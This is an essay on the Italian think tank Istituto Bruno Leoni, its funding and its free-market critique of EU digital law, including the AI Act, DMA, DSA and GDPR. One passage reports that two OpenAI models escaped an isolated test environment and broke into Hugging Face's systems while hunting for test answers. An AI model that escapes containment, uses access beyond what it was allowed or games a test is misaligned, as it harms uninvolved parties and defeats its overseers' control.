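# Istituto Bruno Leoni and the free-market critique of the EU AI Act

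## The institute, its funding and the laws it criticises

The Istituto Bruno Leoni (IBL) is an Italian think tank, with offices in Milan and Turin, that promotes free-market ideas. Its researchers write on tax, energy, competition, privatisation and the welfare state, and in recent years they have also written about how the European Union regulates digital technology. They broadly argue that EU law prescribes too much too early and that Europe loses innovation as a result. One of the laws they criticise is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk.

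Most accounts say Istituto Bruno Leoni was founded in 2003, but its own FAQ dates the formal association to 2004. The association later set up a foundation, and an American charity, Friends of IBL, also supports the work. The Otto von Habsburg Foundation's *Omaggio a Bruno Leoni* credits the initiative to three scholars, Carlo Lottieri, Alberto Mingardi and Carlo Stagnaro. The directory On Think Tanks lists four more founders: Carol Erickson, Franco Forlin, Sergio Leali and Tito Tettamanti, a Swiss lawyer and investor. Mingardi (2026), in *Il Premio Bruno Leoni a un grande uomo d’impresa*, remembers a group of three people who had no office and used a cigarette packet as a safe.

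Two of the three founders still run the institute. Mingardi, who teaches the history of political thought at IULM University in Milan, is director general. Stagnaro directs research and previously headed the technical staff of Italy's minister of economic development. As of 2025, the president was Franco Debenedetti, a former industrial manager who sat in the Italian Senate from 1994 to 2006.

By the end of 2021 IBL had published 194 briefing papers, 349 short policy comments in its Focus series, 116 papers on classical and contemporary authors, and about 240 books and e-books from its own publishing house. Briefing papers have come more slowly since then. Istituto Bruno Leoni's *L’autonomia differenziata* (2025), on regional finance, is number 203, the ninth in three years. IBL's staff also teach introductory economics in secondary schools, answer public consultations in Rome and Brussels,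 and give evidence to parliamentary inquiries.

Under an IBL rule that applies to everything it publishes, researchers speak for themselves and do not necessarily express the institute's position. People at the institute reached opposite conclusions on pandemic policy, for example. An argument in an IBL book is therefore primarily the view of whoever signed it.

IBL belongs to two networks of like-minded organisations. The Atlas Network, an American non-profit formerly called the Atlas Economic Research Foundation, supports free-market think tanks around the world with grants, training and prizes. *Riconoscimenti*, IBL's list of its awards, includes two early Atlas grants, one from a $10,000 scheme in 2004 and another in 2008, when Atlas picked nine institutes from more than 180 applicants. Atlas has also contributed to an IBL book and to a research project on entrepreneurship.

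The second network, EPICENTER (the European Policy Information Center), works directly on EU policy. It describes itself as an initiative of ten think tanks but now lists more than twenty organisations. The Institute of Economic Affairs in London and Timbro in Stockholm are among the best known. IBL was a founding member, and Stagnaro is one of the network's fellows. EPICENTER publishes briefings for a Brussels audience, including a 2026 paper on the revision of EU tobacco taxes, and its members promote common projects in their own countries. In 2025, for example, IBL publicised the Nanny State Index in Italy, which ranks European countries by how heavily they regulate eating, drinking, smoking and vaping. A 2025 EPICENTER report applies the same outlook to AI policy.

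### Leoni's argument about legislation

Bruno Leoni (1913–1967) taught at the University of Pavia, founded the journal *Il Politico*, and became president of the Mont Pelerin Society, the international association of liberal scholars that the economist Friedrich Hayek had started in 1947. His best-known book, *Freedom and the Law* (1961), takes an argument that Hayek and Ludwig von Mises had made against central planning and applies it to parliaments. A planner who allocates steel needs to know what each possible user would give up to get it. Prices carry that information, but they arise only when people trade, so a planner without a market has to guess. Leoni thought legislators had to guess too, because they write general rules without knowing which conflicts will arise, what each side will have expected, or which solutions will hold up. Judges learn these things from the disputes people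 bring to them, one at a time, and later judges correct earlier ones. Leoni also argued that a precise statute may be repealed after the next election, whereas case law changes slowly, so someone planning ten years ahead may be safer relying on case law.

Leoni wrote about law in general, long before today's technology laws existed. Marsonet (2026), in *Bruno Leoni, lo scienziato sociale da leggere e studiare*, reports the philosopher Raimondo Cubeddu's view that Leoni saw two threats to individual freedom, economic planning and excessive legislation. IBL's writers make a similar argument about the digital economy. In *Le sfide delle politiche digitali in Europa*, the institute's book on digital policy, Sileoni and Stagnaro (2024) write that rules prescribing specific conduct inevitably reflect what lawmakers knew about the technology when they wrote them. They add that constantly changing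 rules deprive firms of the stability that risky investment needs. The passage contains both of Leoni's themes, though it invokes competition economics and doesn't mention him.

The policy they draw from it is also milder than Leoni's. They prefer ex post enforcement, in which authorities act case by case against proven harm, to ex ante regulation, which prescribes conduct before anyone has shown harm. But they accept ex ante rules for networks that competitors cannot duplicate, and they would rely on antitrust law for enforcement, which is itself legislation. The knowledge argument also extends beyond technology. Morgia (2026), in *PPWR, Adam Smith e l’arte di non sapere*, number 389 in the Focus series, mocks the EU's faith that enough requirements, targets and definitions can control even packaging.

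A weakness of relying on cases is that judges learn only from the disputes people bring. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening program may never find out why, in which case there is no lawsuit for the courts to learn from. How well Leoni's argument applies to technology law depends a good deal on how often harms go unnoticed in this way.

### Who pays

IBL is a small institute whose association and foundation together took in €575,000 in 2020, the latest total in its FAQ. The money comes from individuals, companies, trade associations and foundations. Most pay a membership fee or make a general donation, while some pay for a particular book, study or event. Italian taxpayers can assign the institute a small share of their income tax, and public bodies have occasionally financed specific research. The annual dinner, which drew 533 people in 2026, is one of the main sources of funds,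 and Mingardi writes that the schools programme depends on what it raises.

IBL names donors who sponsor a specific piece of work. The 2021 list includes UPS Italia and BAT Italia (the Italian arm of British American Tobacco), which each supported a series of webinars, as well as the software company TeamSystem, the medical device manufacturers' association and the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation, an American charity. Belardinelli, Matsaganis and Stagnaro (2024) thank Confcommercio Genova, a traders' association, for supporting their study, *La libertà economica nelle città italiane*. People and firms that buy seats at the dinner appear in its promotional material. General donors can stay anonymous, although IBL publishes information about the sectors they work in.

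The institute gives three reasons for this. First, it argues that Article 18 of the Italian constitution protects freedom of association and that campaigns to force disclosure are often a form of intimidation. Second, donors may disagree with much of what IBL publishes and should not have to answer for other people's ideas; the institute calls this "perhaps the most important reason". Third, it says that those who ask for the names usually want to discredit a position without arguing against it. The second reason is fair for a company that likes IBL's work on, say, pensions and has no view on anything else. The third is a guess about motives, and it is no answer to a reader who simply wants to know who paid.

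Critics have accused IBL of defending the interests of particular firms. The institute replies that it is "pro market" and not "pro business". It says that it judges policy by the interests of consumers, and that its conclusions quite often displease its own donors, some of whom have complained. It denies that it lobbies or that any of its researchers has been pressured to change a conclusion. It also says that no single donor provides a substantial share of its budget, but outsiders cannot check this because most donors' names and the amounts they give are private.

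The clearest case here is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The copyright page of *Le sfide delle politiche digitali in Europa* thanks the company for supporting the book. Meta has a direct stake in all four of the laws the book discusses and spends heavily to influence EU legislation. Euronews (2025) reported an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 162 large companies and trade associations had spent €343 million on EU lobbying in a year, with Meta among the biggest declared spenders. The defence that IBL often annoys its donors is weak here, because Meta would welcome an argument for lighter digital regulation.

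Meta's sponsorship does not prove that it bought the argument. The institute was founded to oppose overregulation and would probably have opposed this regulation anyway, and Stagnaro had already questioned the permanence of the big platforms' market power in a 2022 IBL report with Aina Turillazzi. The book also features politicians of several parties and Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Sponsorship can plausibly change the choice of subject, because a think tank with half a million euros a year cannot write about everything, and a sponsor makes it easier to write about one thing than another. The sensible course is to note the sponsor and judge the arguments on their evidence.

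The same quarrel has gone on for longer over climate. In a chapter of *Climate Obstruction across Europe* (2024), Marco Grasso, Stella Levantesi and Serena Beqja describe IBL as Italy's most prominent think tank promoting climate change denial and delay. IBL replies that humans cause climate change, that it is "perhaps the greatest challenge" facing humanity, and that it requires drastic emission cuts, which the institute wants to achieve by market means. IBL also says that energy companies supplied only 3.5 per cent of its budget in 2020.

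### The four laws

The oldest law in dispute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground, such as the consent of the person concerned, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Organisations may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, and must report most breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. Individuals can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data. The rules also apply to companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and fines can go up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities, such as Italy's Garante, enforce the rules.

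The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 deals with online content. A platform is generally not liable for illegal material its users post until it knows about it, and it has no general duty to monitor posts. But it must give people a way to report illegal content, explain its decisions to remove posts, and let users contest them. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, for instance to minors, public health or elections, then take steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

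Its companion, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, is about competition and applies only to "gatekeepers", large platform companies designated by the European Commission. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it has yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, or combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent. It must let users install apps from other stores and let businesses offer customers better terms elsewhere. These duties apply without any finding that the company has harmed competition, which makes the DMA a clear example of ex ante regulation. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

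The AI Act passed the European Parliament by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. As adopted, it sorts uses of AI by risk and bans those in the highest category, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. The next category, high-risk systems, covers AI in the safety components of certain regulated products and AI in listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Before selling such a system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must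 be labelled. The Act adds almost no requirements for all other systems, such as spam filters. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, has since postponed and changed parts of these rules.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large systems that can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Their providers must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

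## The case against the AI Act

In the preface to their 2024 book, Sileoni and Stagnaro ask whether Europe's eagerness to regulate is one reason it produces so little AI. They open with two charts. For many months Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, kept a pie chart pinned to his profile on X that divided the continents into those with AI rules (Europe, in blue) and those without (all the others, in orange). Matteo Zullo, a researcher and YouTuber, replied with a chart of where AI was most advanced, with the colours reversed.

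The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it can't explain why Europe was already behind. The preface raises the suspicion that EU digital law as a whole, beginning with the GDPR, is responsible. The two authors predict that under the AI Act, Europe will increasingly become a market that receives some of what others invent.

### Rules that come before the technology

The EU used to regulate online business mainly by adapting existing rules, such as those on competition or consumer protection. Sileoni and Stagnaro argue that the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA broke with this approach by prescribing in detail how firms must behave to operate in Europe. In their view, the AI Act goes further because it sets minimum standards for a sector whose potential is not yet known.

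Their objection depends on the view that firms invent things to win customers from competitors, so the law has to let them develop and sell new products, try new ways of making money, enter markets, and fail. Even rules with good reasons behind them restrict some of this. The preface follows the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner in treating regulation as a kind of tax. Somebody bears the cost of every obligation, so a legislator should ask who pays and whether the benefit is worth it.

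The Act's free-market critics think rules are especially harmful when they prescribe conduct. If a law lists the steps a firm must take, the firm has to follow them even after better ones appear. A law that only forbids a result, such as discrimination, lets the firm use any method that avoids it, including one discovered after the law passed. Human oversight, which the Act requires for high-risk systems, is a good safeguard while people catch the systems' mistakes. But if the systems became more accurate than their overseers, people who overruled them could make the results worse.

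The Act is less rigid than this suggests. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves much of the engineering detail to technical standards, which are easier to revise than a statute. But this flexibility also means that a firm reading the law can't tell exactly what it must do.

Sileoni and Stagnaro also point out that European regulators have predicted the industry badly. The Commission pursued Microsoft while Apple and Google were growing into its competitors, and later watched four big technology companies while a different company brought AI into people's homes. This is a good argument against rules that rest on guesses about which companies will dominate, but a weaker one against rules on hiring software, because people had known for years that a program trained on past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them.

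The preface's other complaint is that frequent rule changes add political risk to the ordinary risk that a product won't work or won't sell, and that some firms will then move their research to more reliable countries. The preface also says the EU issues new obligations before firms and authorities have learned to apply the previous ones.

Italy supplemented the AI Act with Law 132, which took effect on 10 October 2025, eleven months after the book came out. The law made Italy the first member state with a general national law on AI, as Cleary Gottlieb noted in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). The official text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), sets out principles and instructs the government to write further decrees, so firms had to wait for part of the content. *Veltroni calls for rules on AI, but the facts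 tell a different story* (2026), an unsigned article in the daily Il Foglio, objects that the law and its decrees add criminal penalties to the AI Act. It likens European AI policy to the edicts against hired thugs in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*. The governors of Milan reissued those edicts at least eight times between 1583 and 1627, to little effect.

Lawmakers can't easily satisfy both of the preface's complaints, because updating the rules as AI changes makes them unstable and leaving them alone lets them go out of date. Ex post enforcement, which the authors prefer, would remove much of this problem, but the first firms to face a case still couldn't know where the limits are.

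Sileoni and Stagnaro accept intervention if an authority first demonstrates that something is distorting competition and then shows that its remedy is adequate and proportionate. Price-fixing would justify intervention under that test. They also accept that intervention may be warranted when buyers lack information or consumers need protection, provided someone weighs the cost.

But competition is an odd standard for this law. The European Commission, in its questions and answers *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), says the Act is meant to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A program that wrongly rejects women could succeed in a perfectly competitive market if its customers didn't notice or didn't mind. The exception for missing information might justify a good part of the Act, but the preface mentions it only in passing.

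The preface's most specific example of regulation holding back AI is that companies often cannot train models in Europe on adults' public social media posts. This is a dispute about privacy law and has little to do with the AI Act. Meta, the book's sponsor, was a party to it. In June 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

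### The EPICENTER chapter

Three months after the IBL book, EPICENTER published *Digital Revival?* (2025), which Stagnaro edited with Christian Năsulea. Its AI chapter is by two writers from outside IBL, Diana Năsulea of the Institute for Economic Studies – Europe and William Hongsong Wang of the Spanish foundation Fundalib.

Năsulea and Wang begin with AI investment, which they expect to grow between 2025 and 2030 from €41.8 billion to €141.8 billion in the EU, from €66.2 billion to €223.7 billion in the United States, and from €45.5 billion to €154.8 billion in China. They treat the EU's "slower growth" as evidence of the effect of strict regulation. But by these figures all three grow about 3.4 times, so the EU starts from a lower base but doesn't grow more slowly. The figures are also projections of market size, not investment, from the data company Statista.

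The free-market critics' main legal complaint is that the Act is vague. They wrongly claim that it defines AI only by sorting applications into risk levels. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Their complaint is stronger when it concerns the terms "high-risk" and "systemic risk". They worry that a biometric system in a small, controlled setting will face the same requirements as one in a public square. The Act does exempt systems that merely confirm that someone is who they claim to be, but its other boundaries may leave a firm unsure which rules apply to its product.

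People who want AI regulation have made the same complaint. Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, begin by saying that AI undoubtedly needs some rules, and then describe the Act as long, tortuous and very hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence, natural stupidity and other legal idiocies*, a polemic on the legal website MediaLaws, compares its 270 pages with an 1811 edition of the Napoleonic Code, which fits 2,281 articles into 266. Even Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the draft, has said that alarmism and time pressure don't produce solid laws, in an interview that Silicon Continent quotes in *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

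Năsulea and Wang also expect the technology to develop faster than the law. A regulator can assess a spam filter, which does one thing, but the models behind products like ChatGPT have countless uses. They compare regulating these models now to the Continental Congress trying to regulate every use of electricity in the eighteenth century. That comparison would suit a law that tried to list the uses, but the Act mostly requires the companies that make these models to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to test them. Much of that work doesn't depend on foreseeing what each customer will do.

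In its summary, *Digital Revival?* calls for a way to update the Act without rewriting it. The Act already provides one by letting the Commission add uses to the high-risk list or remove them. A piece in MediaLaws makes the opposite complaint, that this power lets the law expand in unpredictable ways and makes it impossible to plan around.

The argument about small firms is stronger. Năsulea and Wang cite an estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, that a high-risk system could cost a business with a turnover of €10 million up to €400,000, or 4 per cent of its revenue. The same bill would be trivial for a company a thousand times larger, so fixed costs like this protect big firms from small ones. The estimate dates from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The chapter also reports a caution from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research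 institute, against applying such costs to AI in general, because they mainly concern high-risk systems, a fairly small part of AI investment.

The chapter's discussion of fines is less careful. It gives the maximum as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, but omits that the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two.

Despite its criticisms, *Digital Revival?* proposes amending the Act rather than repealing it. Its summary calls for clearer definitions, regular updates, and more money and training for small firms. The chapter adds regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a system under an authority's supervision. The Act already provides for these in every member state, with free and priority access for small firms. A firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines but can still face claims for damages. Sandboxes therefore address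 much of the complaint about uncertainty, but they do less to reduce costs because the firm still has to do the compliance work.

### A small firm that ranks job applicants

Hiring software is a useful test of these arguments because it is on the high-risk list and a small firm can make it. A company in Turin with ten employees and a turnover of €2 million might sell a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, trained on its customers' past hiring choices. If those customers mostly hired men, the program may favour applicants whose careers resemble men's, even without data on their sex. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program because of this kind of bias years before the Act.

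Under the Act the company would have to look for such bias in its training data, write a technical file, build in logs, make sure a person can overrule the ranking, run a quality management system and register the product in an EU database. After the sale it would have to monitor the product and report serious incidents. The company would check its own compliance, without needing approval from an outside body. It could use simplified documentation, and its maximum fine for breaking these rules would be 3 per cent of turnover, or €60,000. Employers have duties too, including telling applicants that they use such a system. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these requirements until December 2027.

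Applicants would have some protection even without the Act. Italian law forbids employers to discriminate when they hire, whether or not they mean to. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, which can include statistics, the employer has to prove there was none. An employer ordered to pay damages can try to recover them from the software company under their contract.

The applicant would find it much harder to sue the software company herself. She has no contract with it, and would have to prove both its fault and her loss. The EU's revised product liability rules extend to software from 9 December 2026, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so she could not use them to claim for a missed job.

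Enforcement after the fact can work. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated through a program that ranked its riders. The program treated riders who missed a booked shift because of a strike the same as riders who missed one for no good reason. Trade unions brought the case and won €50,000, years before the AI Act. But the riders knew about the ranking, and they had colleagues to compare experiences with and unions that could sue on their behalf. A rejected job applicant usually knows only about her own rejection. She would need statistics about the other applicants, and if anyone has them, it is the employer.

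Here the Act would help the case-by-case enforcement that Sileoni and Stagnaro prefer. If the employer tells the applicant about the program, she knows to ask about it, and the logs give a court something to examine. The European Commission's overview, *Legge sull'IA*, uses hiring as an example of a decision that is hard to check for unfairness, because often nobody can find out why an AI system reached it. That is a good reason to require notice, logs and bias tests, but a weaker reason to require a quality management system or an EU register, which would help the applicant less. A lighter law could drop the last two requirements, cut the Turin company's costs and keep most of the benefit.

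In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Brando and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites, and ask in their full title whether such AI is innovation at all. That is a fair question about a biased program, but the Act also imposes costs on companies with fair programs, because they have to prove that their programs are fair.

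The Turin company is also unusual. The Act would require almost nothing of it if it sold software that suggested recipes. The preface describes AI as a boiling cauldron that Europe has put in harness, which exaggerates how much of the field the Act's heavy duties cover.

### Waiting for harm

*Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026), also in Il Foglio, describes the difficulty of deciding when to regulate a new technology. Weak rules may arrive only after a few firms control the market and the damage is done, while rigid ones can stifle useful applications and favour the dominant firms, which can best afford to adapt.

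MediaLaws argues for waiting to regulate with a story in which the engineers Benz and Daimler bring their engine to Brussels. The Commission predicts more than a million road deaths and global warming, and regulates the engine so heavily that they leave for America. The joke works because most readers would rather have cars. But the officials were right about the deaths and the warming, and real governments took decades to make drivers wear seat belts.

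In 1984 the American economist Steven Shavell set out when it is better to let victims sue than to regulate in advance. Lawsuits work better when firms understand their own risks better than regulators do, which is close to Leoni's argument about legislators. They work badly when victims are unlikely to sue, as in the hiring example, or when the harm is greater than the firm could pay for. The unsigned article in Il Foglio is scornful of EU rules but concedes that liability alone is not enough when the damage is systemic and uninsurable.

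On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking skills and were looking for the answers. Il Foglio treats this as simply cheating by a system trained to maximise its score, and adds that the skills that make a model good at writing code also make it good at attacking code.

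Sileoni and Stagnaro wrote their preface about markets, two years before this accident, so applying their preference for ex post enforcement here goes beyond what they wrote. Some of the evidence favours that preference. Il Foglio points out that the security teams of OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the break-in, not a regulator or prosecutor. The Act might not have helped, because it exempts research and testing before release, and the Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until 2 August. The accident was also not a catastrophe, so there was time to learn from it.

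On the other hand, the accident hit a company that was not part of the test, and OpenAI, which was responsible, disclosed it itself. Enforcers who learn from experience also need to know about failures at less forthcoming firms. A duty to report serious incidents would help. This is an ex ante rule, but a light one, because firms could still build what they like.

Il Foglio also calls for rapid incident reporting, independent evaluations of what models can do, and certified containment of test environments, but it expects these to come from engineers and public contracts, not from legislation. The Act already requires incident reports and evaluations from the makers of the most powerful models once they release them. Reports come too late, however, if the first serious accident is one that nobody can reverse or pay for, so the useful evidence about a model capable of that has to come from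 earlier tests.

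## The case against EU data and platform law

IBL's most detailed work on EU technology law concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Defenders of the DMA believe that online markets tend towards monopoly and that competition won't reliably correct this. A social network is more useful when more people are on it, so people join the one their friends use, and a better rival with few users may never grow. Data strengthen this effect, because a platform with many users learns what similar people want and can tailor its service and advertising to them. Most of these services are also free, so a rival can't win customers by charging less. Big platforms may also buy promising competitors while they are still small.

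Sileoni and Stagnaro call these arguments serious. They add that a free platform brings users and advertisers together, rather than simply selling its users, as a popular saying has it. If people who post landscapes care more about picture quality than people who post selfies, a platform can show them advertisements for better camera phones, which may suit everyone. But Sileoni and Stagnaro reject the conclusion that the EU therefore needed a new list of duties and prohibitions.

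### Do gatekeepers last?

The institute published its main response to the Digital Markets Act in April 2022, just after EU negotiators had agreed on the law. In *The implications of the Digital Markets Act for businesses, consumers and innovation*, Turillazzi and Stagnaro (2022) argue that dominant positions online are more fragile than they look, and that the regulation may last longer than the market power it is meant to control. Their evidence is thin, because they name TikTok and Zoom as companies that grew quickly but give no figures showing that any gatekeeper's market share has fallen.

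TikTok shows that a newcomer can break into social media despite network effects, but its owner, ByteDance, soon became a gatekeeper itself, alongside the older companies. In search, Google has led for much longer. The European Commission found in 2017 that the company had held more than 90 per cent of the market in most European countries since at least 2008. Tommaso Edoardo Frosini, a constitutional lawyer who is also sceptical of EU digital law, gives recent shares in the book that Sileoni and Stagnaro edited: 88 per cent of search advertising for Google, 77 per cent of mobile social network traffic for Meta and 74 per cent of e-books for Amazon. These positions may not last forever, but rivals that need customers now can't wait for them to weaken.

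The 2022 report is more persuasive about how companies come under the law. Turillazzi and Stagnaro object that the DMA treats size as a sign of guilt. For example, a large traditional company may sell one product only together with another, a practice called tying, unless an authority proves that this is abusive, whereas a gatekeeper faces a ban and can't defend itself by showing that tying makes its service cheaper or better. They want the Commission to study each market before naming a gatekeeper, explain which network effects concern it, and tailor the duties accordingly. They also want the law and each designation to expire unless renewed. The DMA partly meets this last demand by requiring the Commission to review its list of gatekeepers at least every three years.

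Critics also fear that smaller platforms will stop growing in order to stay below the thresholds. This effect is probably small, because few European firms are close to the thresholds.

### Slow cases and fast rules

Giuseppe Colangelo, who teaches law and economics at the University of Basilicata, wrote the DMA chapter in the book by Sileoni and Stagnaro. He thinks the law responds to a supposed failure of antitrust enforcement rather than a market failure. In an ordinary antitrust case, the authority must define the market, show that the company dominates it, show that its conduct restricts competition, and consider any benefits. The DMA removes all these steps. Colangelo says each of its duties closely matches an earlier case. The authorities won nearly all of those cases, so he doubts they needed a shortcut, although he concedes that they were too lenient about mergers for a time.

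The reply is that Google's competitors won too late. The Commission spent about seven years investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. It decided against the company in 2017, but the Court of Justice did not end the dispute until September 2024. A competing site that had lost its visitors years earlier gained little from that victory.

Colangelo calls the Google case an exception and puts the average investigation of a digital platform at about two years. But that average leaves out appeals, which took years in one of his own examples. Enel, an Italian energy company, wanted its app for finding and booking charging points to work on Android Auto, Google's system for car screens, but Google refused. Italy's competition authority penalised Google in April 2021 and told it to create a template for such apps. The Court of Justice answered the Italian judges'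 questions about the case almost four years later, in February 2025.

The DMA has been faster so far. The Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024, and thirteen months later it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Apple had limited how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its store. Meta had made users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their data for advertising. Both companies went to court, so Colangelo was right that litigation would continue. But Apple changed its terms within months, and Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

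The DMA lets the Commission specify the measures a gatekeeper must take, so Colangelo was wrong to write that it can't tell a gatekeeper exactly how to comply. In March 2025 the Commission set out in detail how Apple must make iPhones work with other companies' headphones and watches. In January 2026 it began a similar procedure for Google, on giving access to search data and opening Android to rival AI services.

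This record supports the DMA's defenders on speed. It is much weaker evidence of results, because a fine or a new menu doesn't show that rivals gained customers or that prices fell. The slower method also has the advantage of giving a company the chance to prove, during an investigation, that its conduct does more good than harm. This matters because the same conduct can help one group of a platform's users and hurt another.

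Colangelo's complaint about overlapping rules is also strong. The EU wanted one law for the whole single market, but the DMA leaves countries free to toughen their own competition laws, and several have done so. Mariateresa Maggiolino of Bocconi University, who describes the Italian case in the same book, compares lawmakers who add rules this way to people who go shopping while hungry. Since 2022, Italian law has presumed that a business depends economically on a digital platform if the platform is decisive for reaching customers or suppliers. A gatekeeper could therefore face similar complaints in Rome and Brussels.

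### Open phones and safe phones

Turillazzi and Stagnaro argue that requiring companies to allow sideloading, the installation of apps from outside their own stores, reduces choice. Android already allowed sideloading, while Apple checked every app and sold its phones partly on their security, so customers could pick the system they preferred. They argue that if the law makes both systems open, people who value security are worse off and nobody is better off.

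The second half of that claim is overstated. An iPhone owner who trusts Apple's store can keep using it, and a developer who dislikes Apple's terms gains an alternative. But the iPhone owner is worse off if an app she needs moves to another store, or if a fraudster persuades her to install a fake app.

In *Vivere pericolosamente*, the IBL author Colangelo (2025) takes a more moderate line, accepting that the DMA exists to increase competition and treating security as a limit on how far it can go. Colangelo argues that the Commission should therefore seek as much competition as is compatible with adequate security, taking into account how each company's system works. The Court of Justice had just applied a similar principle in the Android Auto case, where it held that a dominant company that designs a platform for other firms' products must give them access unless this is technically impossible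 or would endanger the platform.

Colangelo also warns gatekeepers not to use security as an excuse to avoid complying with competition law. He cites the precedent of open banking, where EU law required banks to share a customer's account data with authorised payment firms at the customer's request, and to protect the accounts with two-factor authentication. The Commission later found that this authentication had reduced fraud. Phones are a harder case because anyone can write an app, whereas the banks deal only with authorised firms. The Commission also depends on Apple and Google for much of the technical information, and both have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Colangelo recognises that they know more than the regulator, but the cooperation he proposes works only if they are candid.

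### Illegal posts and lawful ones

The main free-market worry about the Digital Services Act (DSA) is over-blocking, in which platforms remove lawful posts to be safe. Piotr Oliński, a legal analyst at the Polish think tank FOR, makes this argument in *Digital Revival?*, the EPICENTER report that Stagnaro and Năsulea edited. The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, provided the national law is compatible with EU law, although the report's introduction says the act fails to define it. This definition leaves platforms to apply 27 countries' rules on matters such as insult, defamation and hate speech.

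Suppose someone reports a harsh post about a local politician. The platform may be liable if it leaves the post up and it turns out to be illegal, but if it removes a lawful post, it usually has only one annoyed user to deal with. A cautious company will therefore remove too much, especially when it can't tell where the legal line is. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post "manifestly illegal" content, so a broad reading of that phrase could get people suspended as well as their posts removed. Users' right to an explanation and an appeal reduces this risk, but only for those who appeal.

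The evidence is mixed. Critics made the same prediction about an earlier German law that required large social networks to delete unlawful posts quickly. Oliński reports that in the law's first years only a minority of complaints led to blocking, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show how many of the blocked posts were lawful. He also cites research which found that little of the "hateful" content Facebook removes is illegal. However, Facebook has its own rules against such content, so the law isn't necessarily to blame.

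Oliński is also concerned about political misuse of the DSA. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, published a letter reminding Elon Musk of his duties under the law shortly before Musk was due to talk to Donald Trump on X. Oliński calls this a dangerous attempt to politicise the law, and it is hard to disagree. In its narrower formal case against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not over a failure to delete posts. Over-blocking is still possible, since a platform may delete posts for fear of a fine even if none is ever imposed.

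His remedies are modest. He wants the Commission to issue guidelines clarifying that over-blocking violates the DSA, to follow human rights case law, and to review the reporting duties after a few years.

### Privacy as protectionism

Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich, a professor of comparative law at Roma Tre University, accuses the EU of a kind of data protectionism. In an essay that Sileoni and Stagnaro reprint in their book, he argues that ordinary protectionism makes no sense for data. Tariffs wouldn't work well because the value of data depends on what someone does with it, and governments worry about data leaving the country, not entering it. Some therefore require companies to keep data within their borders, mainly to protect national sovereignty. Zeno-Zencovich compares a country without such controls to one that lets others exploit its natural resources and then buys them back as processed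 goods.

Zeno-Zencovich argues that the GDPR achieves much the same thing indirectly. It covers practically all data, because almost everything can be traced to a person, and it forbids transfers to countries without "adequate" protection, a test that he thinks barely half a dozen pass. The Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transfers to the United States. He finds it slightly hypocritical of the EU to preach the free flow of data while restricting it. But he thinks it understandable that the EU does not want to become a colony of American and Chinese technology, and points out that the United States also restricts data when Chinese companies are involved. He doubts that keeping data at home breaks trade law if the rule applies to everyone. The editors are harsher in their preface, where they say that the policy betrays its declared aims.

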